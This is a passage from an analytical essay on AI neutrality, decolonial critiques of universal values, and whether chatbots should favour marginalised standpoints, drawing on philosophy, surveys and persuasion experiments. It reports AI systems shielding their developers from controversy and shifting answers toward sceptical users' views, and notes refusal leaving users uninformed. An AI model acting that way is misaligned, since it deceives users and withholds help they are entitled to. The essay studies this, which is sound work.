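Uma Narayan, who raised the charge of paternalism over veiling, argues in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998) that both colonisers and their opponents often describe cultures as sealed packages, each with its own fixed values. Her examples include sati, the widow-burning that Spivak also discusses. Only some Hindu communities practised it, but the colonial debate helped turn it into a symbol of Indian tradition as a whole.

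Descriptions of "Western values" are just as selective. People who say that the West values equality leave out slavery and colonial rule, under which Western governments denied equality to millions. Narayan adds that leaders often accept new technology but condemn women's demands for change as "Westernisation". Indian feminists who campaign against dowry killings are responding to conditions in India, and calling their views foreign is a way of dismissing them.

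This objection applies more to Varshney than to the other decolonial writers. He contrasts universalist Western ethics with a flexible Hindu tradition, though he grants that both have exceptions and that critics may find his account of Hinduism idealised. Zhang and Lu largely share Narayan's concern. Developers can respond by representing the arguments within a culture, such as those between Dalit critics and defenders of caste, without naming one side as the culture's authentic voice.

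### Local norms and the rights of women and minorities

Representing a disagreement within a culture does not settle which side a model should act on. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that most cultures are patriarchal to some degree, and that giving groups special rights can strengthen the men who speak for them. One of her examples was France, which in the 1980s quietly allowed immigrant men to bring in more than one wife. Some of the wives told reporters that they found the arrangement unbearable in France.

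Okin's critics accused her of judging minority cultures by their worst practices and her own by its ideals. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that she relied on stereotypes about Islam and spoke for women who could speak for themselves. The political theorist Bonnie Honig argued that practices outsiders see as oppressive, including veiling, can mean different things to the women involved. But neither objection shows that a group's leaders always represent its women, and the French example supports Okin's view that they sometimes don't.

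The philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of group rights. External protections shield a group from decisions by the larger society, for example by letting a small nation keep schools in its own language. Internal restrictions let a group limit the freedom of its own members. Kymlicka supports many external protections and opposes internal restrictions.

Kymlicka's distinction suggests a rule for locally tuned models. A community could choose the language, examples and customs that a model uses, but could not make it hide members' legal options from them. If a woman asked how to leave a violent husband, the model could mention mediation by elders as long as it also told her about shelters and divorce. Okin replied to Kymlicka that many restrictions on women are informal and occur at home, where his distinction is hard to apply. Similarly, a model could follow the rule by telling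 the woman about divorce but still make it sound shameful.

Laws on homosexuality pose the same problem, and show that a local norm may be a colonial import. Britain introduced India's law against gay sex in 1860, and the Supreme Court decriminalised gay sex between consenting adults in 2018. Varshney wants developers to be able to tune models to a community's values and to local regulations. Before 2018, a model tuned this way might have treated a rule written by colonial officials as an expression of Indian values.

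### Whether the critique depends on universal values

Critics of moral absolutism seem to rely on a universal principle themselves, because they hold that it is wrong everywhere for one people to dominate another. If all values were local, a company could answer that its own culture accepts imposing its values on others, and decolonial critics would have no basis for objecting.

Varshney can avoid this difficulty because his framework keeps common duties alongside particular ones. He is less convincing on the objection that models without firm controls would be dangerous. He cites an argument that the added risk from open models is negligible, then describes dismantling such "paternalistic" objections as part of decolonisation. The argument dates from 2023, and whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a factual question that developers must reassess for each more capable model.

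Serene Khader argues in *Decolonizing Universalism* (2018) that feminists can oppose sexist oppression everywhere without expecting every society to adopt Western individualism or Western family life. A pluralistic model based on this view would apply a short list of protections everywhere and allow each community wide freedom in how it lives by them.

Varshney describes the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic drew on for its model Claude, as an example of moral universalism open to the charge of coloniality. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. But Chinese and Lebanese delegates helped draft it, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. Anti-colonial movements later appealed to human rights when campaigning for independence. This history is a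 reason to let people who had no vote reconsider the text, though it also suggests they might keep much of it.

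## Whether neutrality between unequal groups is neutral

When people cannot agree on which values a model should apply, the model can stay out of their disputes as a compromise. Critics argue that this helps the stronger group when the groups are unequal.

### The argument from inaction

In *The Politics of Education*, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire (1985) disagreed with Christians who wanted churches in Latin America to keep out of politics. He argued that staying out of a struggle between strong and weak "means to side with the powerful, not to be neutral". He made a similar complaint about charity and sermons that comfort poor people but leave social structures unchanged. He also wanted privileged people to give up certain myths, including the idea that education, science and technology are neutral.

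According to a saying attributed to Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop who campaigned against apartheid, a mouse whose tail is under an elephant's foot will not appreciate a bystander's neutrality. This Is Africa traces the saying to a 1984 book by Robert McAfee Brown, while the quotation collection WIST (2011) lists it only as "attributed".

In *Repressive Tolerance* (1965), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued that even a fair hearing could favour the stronger side. He granted that all points of view could be heard in the United States, but thought people judged them using ideas they had already absorbed from powerful institutions. If a magazine printed both a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI, he expected the favourable one to win because readers already thought well of the FBI. He also objected to newscasters who reported the murder of civil rights workers in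 the same tone as the weather. He concluded that tolerance which refuses to take sides "protects the already established machinery of discrimination".

Marcuse proposed withdrawing tolerance from the political Right, including by denying freedom of speech and assembly to groups that promoted racial discrimination or opposed extending public services such as medical care. But if powerful interests already controlled the media and the government, as he believed, they would probably have controlled the censorship too. Critics of neutrality can agree with him about the problem without supporting his solution.

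The argument that these writers share has four steps:

1. Two parties are unequal.
2. If nobody intervenes, the stronger party prevails.
3. A neutral party does not intervene.
4. So neutrality helps the stronger party.

Whether step 4 follows depends on what "helps" means. The elephant would be standing on the mouse's tail even if nobody were watching, so the bystander helps the elephant only compared with someone who would push it off. A critic who calls this taking the elephant's side has to show that the bystander should have pushed it off.

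A chatbot differs from a bystander because people use it in place of other sources. A tenant who takes a dispute to a neutral chatbot instead of to a tenants' union, which would have argued her case, may be worse off than if the chatbot did not exist. She is probably better off if she would otherwise have asked nobody.

Step 3 also describes some neutral systems better than others. A model that refuses to discuss evictions does not intervene, but a model that explains the legal positions of both landlord and tenant does intervene, and its explanation may be more useful to one of them.

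### Young's critique of impartiality

Young makes a different claim, that nobody can be impartial. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she calls the ideal of impartiality "an impossibility, a fiction" (quoted in SuperSummary, a study guide). An impartial judge is supposed to set aside personal history, feelings and attachments, and to reason as anyone would. Young thinks that people who claim to have done this present one outlook as if it were everyone's. That outlook is usually a dominant group's, so presenting it this way contributes to what she calls cultural imperialism.

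The ideal of impartiality can also keep people out of politics. Garrett (2014), in *Recovering an Ideal*, summarises Young's criticism of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who expected each citizen to judge impartially what was good for everyone. People who assumed women were too emotional to do this could use that expectation to justify excluding them.

Garrett replies that these critics confuse impartiality with objectivity. Being objective means stepping back from everyone's viewpoint, whereas being impartial, in his sense, means taking in other people's viewpoints by listening to them, not just imagining them. People are more impartial the better they listen. On this view, a developer who wanted an impartial answer about deportation would ask detained immigrants for their arguments instead of guessing at them.

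This is a useful ideal, but Garrett goes too far when he claims that the feminist critique does not apply to contemporary democracies. Fricker's account of testimonial injustice shows that people can listen to a witness and still give her too little credibility.

Young's claim also fits awkwardly with the argument from inaction. If nobody can be neutral, the neutral party in step 3 doesn't exist. Critics could still use both arguments against people who call themselves neutral, by saying that these people fail to intervene and also mistake their own outlook for a neutral one.

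### Neutrality of procedure, aim and effect

Political philosophers distinguish several kinds of neutrality. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about rent control by giving landlords and tenants 100 words each and selecting both sides' arguments in the same way. It has **neutrality of procedure**. If its developer does not intend to favour either side, it also has **neutrality of aim**. But if the answers lead more readers to support the landlords, it lacks **neutrality of effect**.

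If the argument from inaction works, it shows only that a neutral party is not neutral in its effects. The rent control chatbot would still follow an even-handed procedure, and its developer would still not intend to help landlords.

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which outlooks people adopt. Joseph Raz, another political philosopher, likewise thought that any serious political morality would help some ideas of a good life to spread and hinder others. If they are right, every possible chatbot has unequal effects, so these effects are an objection to a particular chatbot only if they are worse than those of some alternative.

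Critics can reply that a developer's good intentions matter less once the developer knows the effects. Suppose a developer learns that balanced answers keep moving readers towards the landlords' side, and changes nothing. Even if the developer doesn't intend that result, they have chosen to let it continue and owe tenants an explanation.

Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several measures of neutrality, even if no system can satisfy all of them, because each reflects a different understanding of neutrality. For the rent control chatbot, this would mean checking how its developer selects the arguments and surveying readers before and after they see the answers.

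### When the stronger side prevails

Whether neutrality has unequal effects depends mainly on step 2, and the answer differs between cases. Suppose that in 1850 an undecided US congressman asks an adviser whether to vote against slavery. The adviser replies that there are serious arguments on both sides, so the congressman decides to wait. This helps the slaveholders, who only need the law to stay as it is.

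However, slaveholders did not always welcome a balanced debate. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. Equal time for both sides would have helped the abolitionists, who were getting none. Calling slavery "contested" would also have helped a reader who had never heard anyone question it, though it would still have been a poor answer to a moral question.

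Equal access to facts can help the weaker side more. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant to leave by the end of the week, although the law requires two months' notice. A chatbot gives the correct notice period to anyone who asks. The landlord's lawyer already knew it, so only the tenant learns something. If the chatbot refused to discuss the dispute, the landlord would lose nothing and the tenant might move out.

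But the tenant benefits only if the law protects her. If it allows evictions at a week's notice, the correct answer will not keep her in her home. A landlord with 500 flats may also benefit more from the same chatbot by using it to draft 500 notices.

In Marcuse's example of the two FBI reports, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the FBI behaves well, or odds of 4 to 1. If the favourable report triples those odds and the unfavourable one divides them by three, the reader ends up back at 4 to 1, so the balanced presentation preserves the existing opinion, much as Marcuse feared. But if the favourable report only repeats what the reader already knew, it should not change the odds, and the unfavourable one then reduces them to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent. Balance can therefore weaken a dominant view among readers who have heard only one side before, provided they take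 the new evidence seriously, which Marcuse doubted.

In some conflicts, an outsider that takes sides cannot help at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners of war, who are at their captors' mercy, and governments admit its staff partly because it is neutral. Yet in October 1942 its leaders decided against a public appeal over the persecution of civilians, while Nazi Germany was murdering Europe's Jews. The organisation has since acknowledged that its response to the Holocaust was a failure.

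Step 2 seems most reliable when the stronger party benefits from delay and the weaker party already knows the relevant facts. It is least reliable when the weaker party lacks information or a chance to be heard, which a neutral system can provide.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give the argument from inaction as one of several reasons for the claim in their title, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They add that neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance, and that a moderate position is still a position. There are also technical obstacles, since training data and raters introduce bias, and a model's answers vary, so one that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

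These reasons do not rule out every kind of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that political principles could be neutral between ideas of the good life if people accept that this neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. They also follow Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to the ecosystem of available systems.

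| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not learn their rights |
| **Output** | Avoidance | The model gives related information without a direct answer | Users may be confused or see a hidden endorsement |
| **Output** | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
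| **Output** | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still influence people |
| **System** | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers cannot suit individual needs |
| **System** | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | Users see fewer opposing views |
| **System** | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | Knowing about a bias may not protect users from it |
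| **Ecosystem** | Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among models with different leanings | Some groups cannot afford to build a model |

The techniques differ in how they affect weaker groups. Refusal would hurt a tenant who does not know her rights, while uniform neutrality would help her if the model told everyone the notice period. Under reflective neutrality, the model would side with the landlord when he used it and with the tenant when she did, so the landlord would never have to hear the tenant's case.

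Fisher and colleagues define neutrality through diversity as variance in the models' answers above some threshold. Two models with sharply opposed views could meet this definition even if wealthy citizens had built both and neither expressed the views of recent immigrants. The definition measures only how much the answers differ, so a group without a model of its own gains little from it.

They also tested several models on a set of questions. Some were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they thought these called for direct answers. GPT-4o answered 65 per cent of these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69 per cent and avoided the question in another 17 per cent. The Declaration bans slavery, so a model that treats its contents as open to debate could make the same mistake as the congressman's adviser. But these totals do not show which rights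 Claude treated this way, and both models date from 2024. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human annotators agreed with its labels in only 75 per cent of the cases they checked.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave it to the people on each side to judge whether an answer is neutral. For a question *x* and a response *y*, let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the two sides' average approval. They first keep only the responses on the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). A response is on this frontier if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From these they pick the response with the smallest gap in approval:

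*y*<sub>neutral</sub> = arg min<sub>*y* ∈ *P*(*x*)</sub> |*s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) − *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*)|.

They call this **maximum equal approval**. The frontier matters because a response that everyone dislikes equally would otherwise count as perfectly neutral.

They tested the definition on 20 disputed US policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral in tone and others strongly partisan. Five models current in early 2026 answered each question in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote one response for each side and a "balanced" response, which contained a short paragraph from each side and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

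The study recruited 7,434 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each response on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often each response achieved maximum equal approval among the eight tested.

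| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT, balanced** | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| **GPT, default** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| **Gemini, default** | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| **Claude, default** | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| **Llama, default** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| **Grok, default** | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| **GPT, conservative** | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
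| **GPT, liberal** | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's default responses were as evenly approved as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, so they rarely reached the frontier. On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. On average, people rated a balanced response only about 0.06 lower than one that agreed with them.

The averages do not show that some participants resisted balanced responses. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent when the response included the other side. One participant complained about a balanced response on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The study measured approval, but not whether reading a response changed anyone's position on the issue.

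### Equal approval and unequal power

Critics of neutrality would object that maximum equal approval gives a dominant side as much influence over the answer as the people it dominates. In 1850, this standard would have favored an answer that supporters and opponents of slavery approved of equally. Stray and colleagues would exclude some positions, such as incitement to violence. But they also argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe once enough people believe it, and slavery had many supporters.

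The definition can also hide the views of the people with the most at stake, because it groups participants by their position on an issue. Suppose 1,000 opponents of deportation rate a response, and 20 of them are undocumented immigrants. If the immigrants rate it 0.2 and everyone else rates it 0.7, the side's average is still 0.69. The response would look as acceptable to opponents as the balanced responses did to liberals in the study, even though the people facing deportation disliked it.

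Requiring equal approval also favours the side that is harder to please. Suppose that as a response leans further towards supporters of deportation, their approval rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8, while opponents' approval falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.5. Both sides give 0.65 at the midpoint. If supporters rate every response 0.1 lower, the scores are equal two-thirds of the way towards the supporters' end. This could benefit a group used to getting its way at the expense of one that has learned to expect little.

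Stray and colleagues recognise the general objection and cite the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, a critic of purely formal equality. One of their three replies is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives the smaller side more weight per person. If 90 people take one side and 10 take the other, each member of the smaller side counts nine times as much as each member of the larger. This protects numerical minorities, but some of them, such as the very rich, are already powerful.

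They start by treating the sides alike, partly because people often dispute which side has more power. This is a good reason to be cautious about broad comparisons between groups, but it is less convincing for narrow ones, such as comparing citizens with immigrants facing deportation.

Their most important reply is that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust. They fear that people will otherwise rely on separate AI systems that tell them what they want to hear, which would make every other dispute harder to resolve. A shared source may also help the weaker side. A citizen who would never open an immigrant group's website might read a detainee's account of detention conditions if it came from a chatbot they trusted.

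The study gives this reply some support, because people who approved of a response also tended to trust the model and say they would use it again. But these were stated intentions after a brief survey. The study did not test a response that deliberately gave the weaker side more space, so it is unclear how much trust such a response would lose.

Stray and colleagues do not think every AI system should be neutral, and they accept that counting one side's approval more may sometimes be right. Their formula allows this, since a developer could aim for a chosen gap in approval instead of equal approval. The developer would still have to decide which side deserved the advantage.

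### How developers and the US government define neutrality

In July 2025, the White House issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order mainly requires neutrality of aim, because it bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can easily see them.

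The order's aim is open to question, because its examples of ideological bias, such as diversity, equity and inclusion, are all ideas associated with the left. Its supporters can answer that it corrects an existing slant, and four of the five default models in the study by Stray and colleagues got higher approval from liberals. But supporters who argue this are defending unequal treatment as a way to offset an imbalance, which is also what critics of neutrality want for marginalised groups.

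AI companies mostly define neutrality in terms of procedure. In 2025 Anthropic described testing its model Claude for "even-handedness" with pairs of requests from opposite political sides, to see whether it answered both equally well. OpenAI's definition of political bias includes expressing the model's own political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing some political requests without good reason. When Meta announced Llama 4 in 2025, it said its goal was for the model to present both sides of a contentious issue.

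Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' evaluations for considering only the liberal–conservative divide in the United States and for not asking people to rate the answers. They add that the companies never rigorously define terms such as "balance" and "bias". A test built around that divide would also miss the inequality that concerns Freire and Young. A model could pass by writing equally good speeches for a Democrat and a Republican who both want more deportations, while leaving out the people they want to deport.

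## Whether AI should favour marginalised standpoints over impartial presentation

If Rawls and Raz are right that no answer to a political question can affect every side equally, a developer can't defend a balanced answer just by calling it balanced, and has to compare it with answers that do more for marginalised groups. From weakest to strongest, a model could:

1. add views that the answer would otherwise leave out
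2. say who holds each view and what they stand to lose
3. give affected people more credence on questions their experience bears on
4. lead with their view
5. advocate it.

### One question, five answers

Suppose someone in a US city asks a chatbot whether the city should move some of its police budget to social services. A balanced answer might be that supporters want social workers to handle mental health crises, while opponents expect slower responses to crime.

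Adding missing views would change an answer about the size of the police budget more than one might expect. In the summer of 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Gallup asked Americans how much time they wanted the police to spend in their area. Among Black Americans, 61 per cent wanted the same amount, 20 per cent wanted more and 19 per cent wanted less. Yet only 18 per cent were very confident that local police would treat them with courtesy and respect, compared with 56 per cent of White Americans. Many Black Americans apparently wanted the same police presence but better conduct. An answer about the size of the budget has no obvious place for that view, or for abolishing police departments, which 22 per cent of Black Americans favoured.

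If the model said who holds each view, the user would see how closely opinions on policing follow people's expectations of the police. Among Black Americans who had no confidence that the police would treat them respectfully, 59 per cent wanted the police to spend less time in their area, compared with 7 per cent of those who were very confident. The model could also explain that a young man whom officers often stop risks humiliation or injury, while a shopkeeper who has been robbed risks another robbery. Ratto and colleagues similarly propose that systems reveal which populations and datasets contributed to an output, and tie each perspective to a social role instead of listing anonymous opinions. The labels have to be narrow, because "Black Americans want less policing" would have misdescribed four in five Black Americans.

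To give affected people more credence, an AI must separate the parts of a question that their experience informs from the parts it doesn't. In a debate over police budgets, residents whom the police have stopped know how officers behave during stops. But they are no better placed than anyone else to estimate how a budget cut would affect burglary across the city, and nobody's experience settles how to weigh fear of the police against fear of crime.

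One informed report about police stops can outweigh several uninformed ones. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that officers in a district are routinely rude to people they stop or rarely are. A resident who was stopped says the officers were rude to her. Her report is three times as likely if rudeness is routine, so the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1. Five residents who have never been stopped say the police seem polite. They have seen little, so each of their reports is only 1.1 times as likely if rudeness is rare. If the reports are independent, dividing 3 by 1.1 five times leaves odds of about 1.9:1 that rudeness is routine. An impartial judge would reason the same way, so giving some people's reports extra credence is compatible with impartiality, provided the extra credence depends on what they were in a position to see.

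**Leading with the marginalised view** keeps the same material but puts that view first. The developer has to decide whose view that is. The answer would open with the case for keeping patrols and changing how officers behave if the developer chose what most Black Americans wanted, or with the case for fewer patrols if the developer chose the view of those who most distrusted the police. Only 12 per cent of Black Americans had no confidence that the police would treat them respectfully, but on Gallup's figures this group made up more than a third of those who wanted less police time.

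Under **advocacy**, the model would argue that the city should move the money, and would mention slower response times only to answer that worry. The Gallup figures can't justify this even if the aim is to follow Black opinion, partly because the survey asked about police time, not budgets.

### Better evidence, correction and harm

Supporters of favouring marginalised standpoints have three good reasons, but each supports different options.

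One argument for favouring marginalised standpoints is that affected people often have better evidence, which is the defensible part of the epistemic advantage thesis. This supports adding their views, attributing them and giving them more credence where their experience is relevant. It doesn't support presenting them first, because the order doesn't make the evidence any better. People with the relevant experience may also disagree about policy. Among Black Americans who said the police had treated them without courtesy or respect in the past year, 45 per cent wanted less police presence in their neighbourhood and 55 per cent wanted the same or more.

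A developer may also want to **correct an existing tilt**. If the model is tilted because its training text or raters left out some views, adding those views corrects it. If the tilt is in what users have already heard, the correction may have to be much stronger. Suppose a user has heard eight arguments for keeping the police budget and two for moving some of it. An answer with three arguments on each side brings the totals to 11 and 5. An answer with six arguments would even the totals, at eight each, only if all six were for moving some of the budget.

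This reason can support leading with a view, and in principle even a one-sided answer, but the model would have to know what the user had already heard. If it gave the same six arguments to an activist who had heard eight for moving the money and two against, the totals would become 14 and 2. The tilt may also be in the opposite direction from the one the developer assumes. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of most default answers more than conservatives did. This reason also stops applying once the tilt is gone.

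The remaining reason is **priority for those who bear the harm**, a moral reason that would apply even if everyone had the same evidence. If a policy exposes one group to injury and slightly raises another group's taxes, a model has grounds for describing the injury first. This reason supports stating the stakes and, where they are very unequal, starting with the people who have most to lose. It would support advocacy only if one also judged that their loss outweighs everything else at issue.

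Giving priority to those who bear the harm doesn't clearly favour either side in debates about policing. The people most exposed to abusive officers often live in the same streets as those most exposed to violent crime, and may be the same people. The principle works better when the question is, for example, whether a town should delay ramps at its station to save money. A delay would leave wheelchair users unable to travel and save other residents a small amount each.

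### Who counts as oppressed

Favouring the oppressed requires someone to identify them, and people disagree about who they are. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,589 adults in April 2025 for *How Much Discrimination Do Americans Say Groups Face in the U.S.?* Seventy per cent of Black adults thought Black people faced a lot of discrimination, compared with 40 per cent of Hispanic, 39 per cent of Asian and 28 per cent of White adults. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see discrimination against most of the groups in the survey, but the Star-Telegram reported that Republicans were more likely to see it against White people, men, religious people and evangelical Christians.

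Such disputes are part of Stray and colleagues' case for treating the sides alike, but they don't show that every answer about who is oppressed is equally good, just as disagreement between white and Black Americans about segregation in 1950 didn't make both views equally good. Public opinion is a poor guide to who is oppressed because it can change when conditions haven't. Pew Research Center reports that perceptions of discrimination against racial and ethnic groups fell over the year before its survey, largely because Republicans' views changed, while Democrats' views hardly did. A developer who ranked groups by public agreement would have had to revise the ranking even if no one's treatment had improved.

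A city's records may show whether its police search Black drivers more often than White drivers, and how often the searches find anything. A model can report that comparison without ranking groups by how oppressed they are. This favours weaker options, such as stating who bears a particular risk, over a general policy of advocating for the oppressed, which would need such a ranking.

### When marginalised people disagree

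Even if people agreed on which groups are marginalised, a rule that AI should favour them wouldn't settle which side a model should take when members of those groups want opposite things. In Gallup's 2020 survey, Asian Americans were the most likely of four racial and ethnic groups to want less police time in their area, at 28 per cent, and Hispanic Americans were the most likely to want more, at 24 per cent. A woman whose husband is violent may want officers to arrive faster, while her undocumented neighbour may fear that any police visit will end in deportation.

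Members of the same group also disagree with one another. Maese and Lloyd's *Gender Gap in Black Adults' Perceptions of Local Policing* reports that 52 per cent of Black women had confidence in their local police, compared with 60 per cent of Black men. Gallup's *Racial Divide on Policing Narrows 5 Years After Floyd Death* reports that 64 per cent of all Black adults had confidence in 2024, up from 55 per cent in 2022, and that older Black adults held more positive views than younger ones. An answer written to fit Black opinion in 2022 would have been somewhat out of date by 2024.

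Disabled people disagree sharply about assisted dying. In Britain, Jane Campbell, a disabled member of the House of Lords, has campaigned against legalising assisted dying because she fears it would put disabled people under pressure to die. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, went to court to find out whether her husband would be prosecuted for helping her travel abroad to die. A model that led with "the disabled view" of assisted dying would have to leave out either Campbell's view or Purdy's.

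A supporter of priority can reply that a marginalised group still deserves to be heard when its members disagree. A model can present the argument between Campbell and Purdy before the views of doctors and politicians, and users would learn more from that argument than from a single position attributed to all disabled people. This is a good approach, but it gives up the idea that putting a marginalised group first means favouring one answer. The same reply can't defend advocacy, because an advocate has to choose one of the group's competing positions.

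### The developer's power

A developer that decides which side deserves support gains power, and may misuse it. The critique of neutrality began as a complaint about unaccountable institutions that shape what people think, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is such an institution. Developers also have their own interests, and *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. A company that does this while speaking up for marginalised groups might find it easiest to favour groups whose demands require nothing of it. For example, it could emphasise the victims of police violence and say little about the people who label its data.

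Critics of neutrality can answer that developers already have the power to decide which views an AI favours. Every default answer includes some views and puts one of them first, and if developers don't choose these deliberately, the result depends on training data and habit. Fisher and colleagues note that private companies in the United States also have free speech rights, so the law may do little to take the choice away from them.

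This reply is correct, but the options give developers different amounts of discretion. Anyone can check whether a model included a view documented in surveys, or correctly said who holds it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a developer's judgment that one side deserves an advocate. Ratto and colleagues call the selection of roles a governance decision, and want systems to record why they selected a role and whether anyone contested it. Critics could also ask whether they would accept the same rule from a developer they distrust. Some people think White men are the victims of discrimination, and a company they ran could sincerely apply "favour the oppressed" to White men.

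### What the persuasion experiments show

The danger depends on how much a model can influence its users. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Talking to an elite debater moved people 8.3 points further towards the position than a non-political chat did, and talking to an AI system moved them 4.6 points further than talking to a debater. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different kinds of human persuader.

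The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Debaters improved only slightly after about eight hours of coaching with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them. But when the experimenters limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

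This is strong evidence against advocacy as a default. If people respond to the number of claims more than to their truth, a model can win an argument for a marginalised group even if the group is wrong, and could win it for the group's opponents in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could give one side an advantage in public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

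AI persuasion could also help weaker groups. In one experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised them by 21.3 pence. A small disability charity that can't afford canvassers could therefore gain a good deal from cheap AI persuasion. For this it needs a model that will argue its case on request, not one that argues for it unasked with everyone. Its opponents would presumably have the same tool.

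The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A single one-sided answer may therefore matter little in the long run. But people use chatbots repeatedly, and the experiments didn't measure the effect of hundreds of slightly tilted answers. The experimenters also told every AI persuader to change people's minds, so the results don't show how far readers move when a model does something milder, such as putting one view first.

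### When users notice a tilt

Users who think an AI system is against them may stop listening to it, and the group it favours would then lose the audience it most needs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 people in the United States out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters claim. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

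The warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent. On a five-point scale, agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 points among people who had read the warning and by 1.20 among people who had read nothing. Those who had read the warning stayed engaged, and wrote and argued more. Afterwards they were somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted AI slightly less in general.

These results only partly support the worry about trust, since the model still had 72 per cent of its usual effect on people who had just read that it was biased against them. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, a 2024 experiment, similarly found that Democrats and Republicans who made political decisions with the help of slanted models moved towards the slant whatever their own party, and that recognising the bias didn't reduce its effect. A tilted system would probably lose some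 users' trust but still influence many of them, which makes the developer's power more worrying and the loss of audience somewhat less so.

Some users prefer answers that favour their own side. On police funding, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower for an answer that gave both sides than for one that gave only theirs. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side. A developer guided by approval among one group's supporters would therefore drift towards advocacy.

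A developer could also decide that it owes users the means to judge for themselves, whatever the effect on trust. Fisher and colleagues list respect for people's autonomy among the moral reasons for neutrality. But someone who doesn't know that a group exists, or what it stands to lose, can't judge well, so adding views and stating the stakes also support autonomy. Changing a user's mind isn't wrong in itself. Stray and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's views.

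Autonomy rules out influence that users can't inspect. Advocacy by default is the clearest example, especially in long messages that make many claims. Participants were poor at detecting false claims, so users depend on an advocate's honesty even when it is honest. A short answer with a few sourced claims would be easier for them to check.

### Where the two camps agree

Neither critics nor defenders of neutrality want balance on settled facts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that nearly all the systems it tested consistently took a position on climate change, with average answers of at least 9.6 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Four systems gave almost the same answers to users who described themselves as strong sceptics. Grok's answers to sceptics moved away from the consensus towards their views, and another system avoided taking a position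 in nearly half of its answers to them. Both camps could object to these responses. The systems also condemned Nazism just as firmly when the user seemed sympathetic to it. Ratto and colleagues say that a system can treat oppressive perspectives as risks or objections instead of as equal parties, and Stray and colleagues would leave out incitement to violence.

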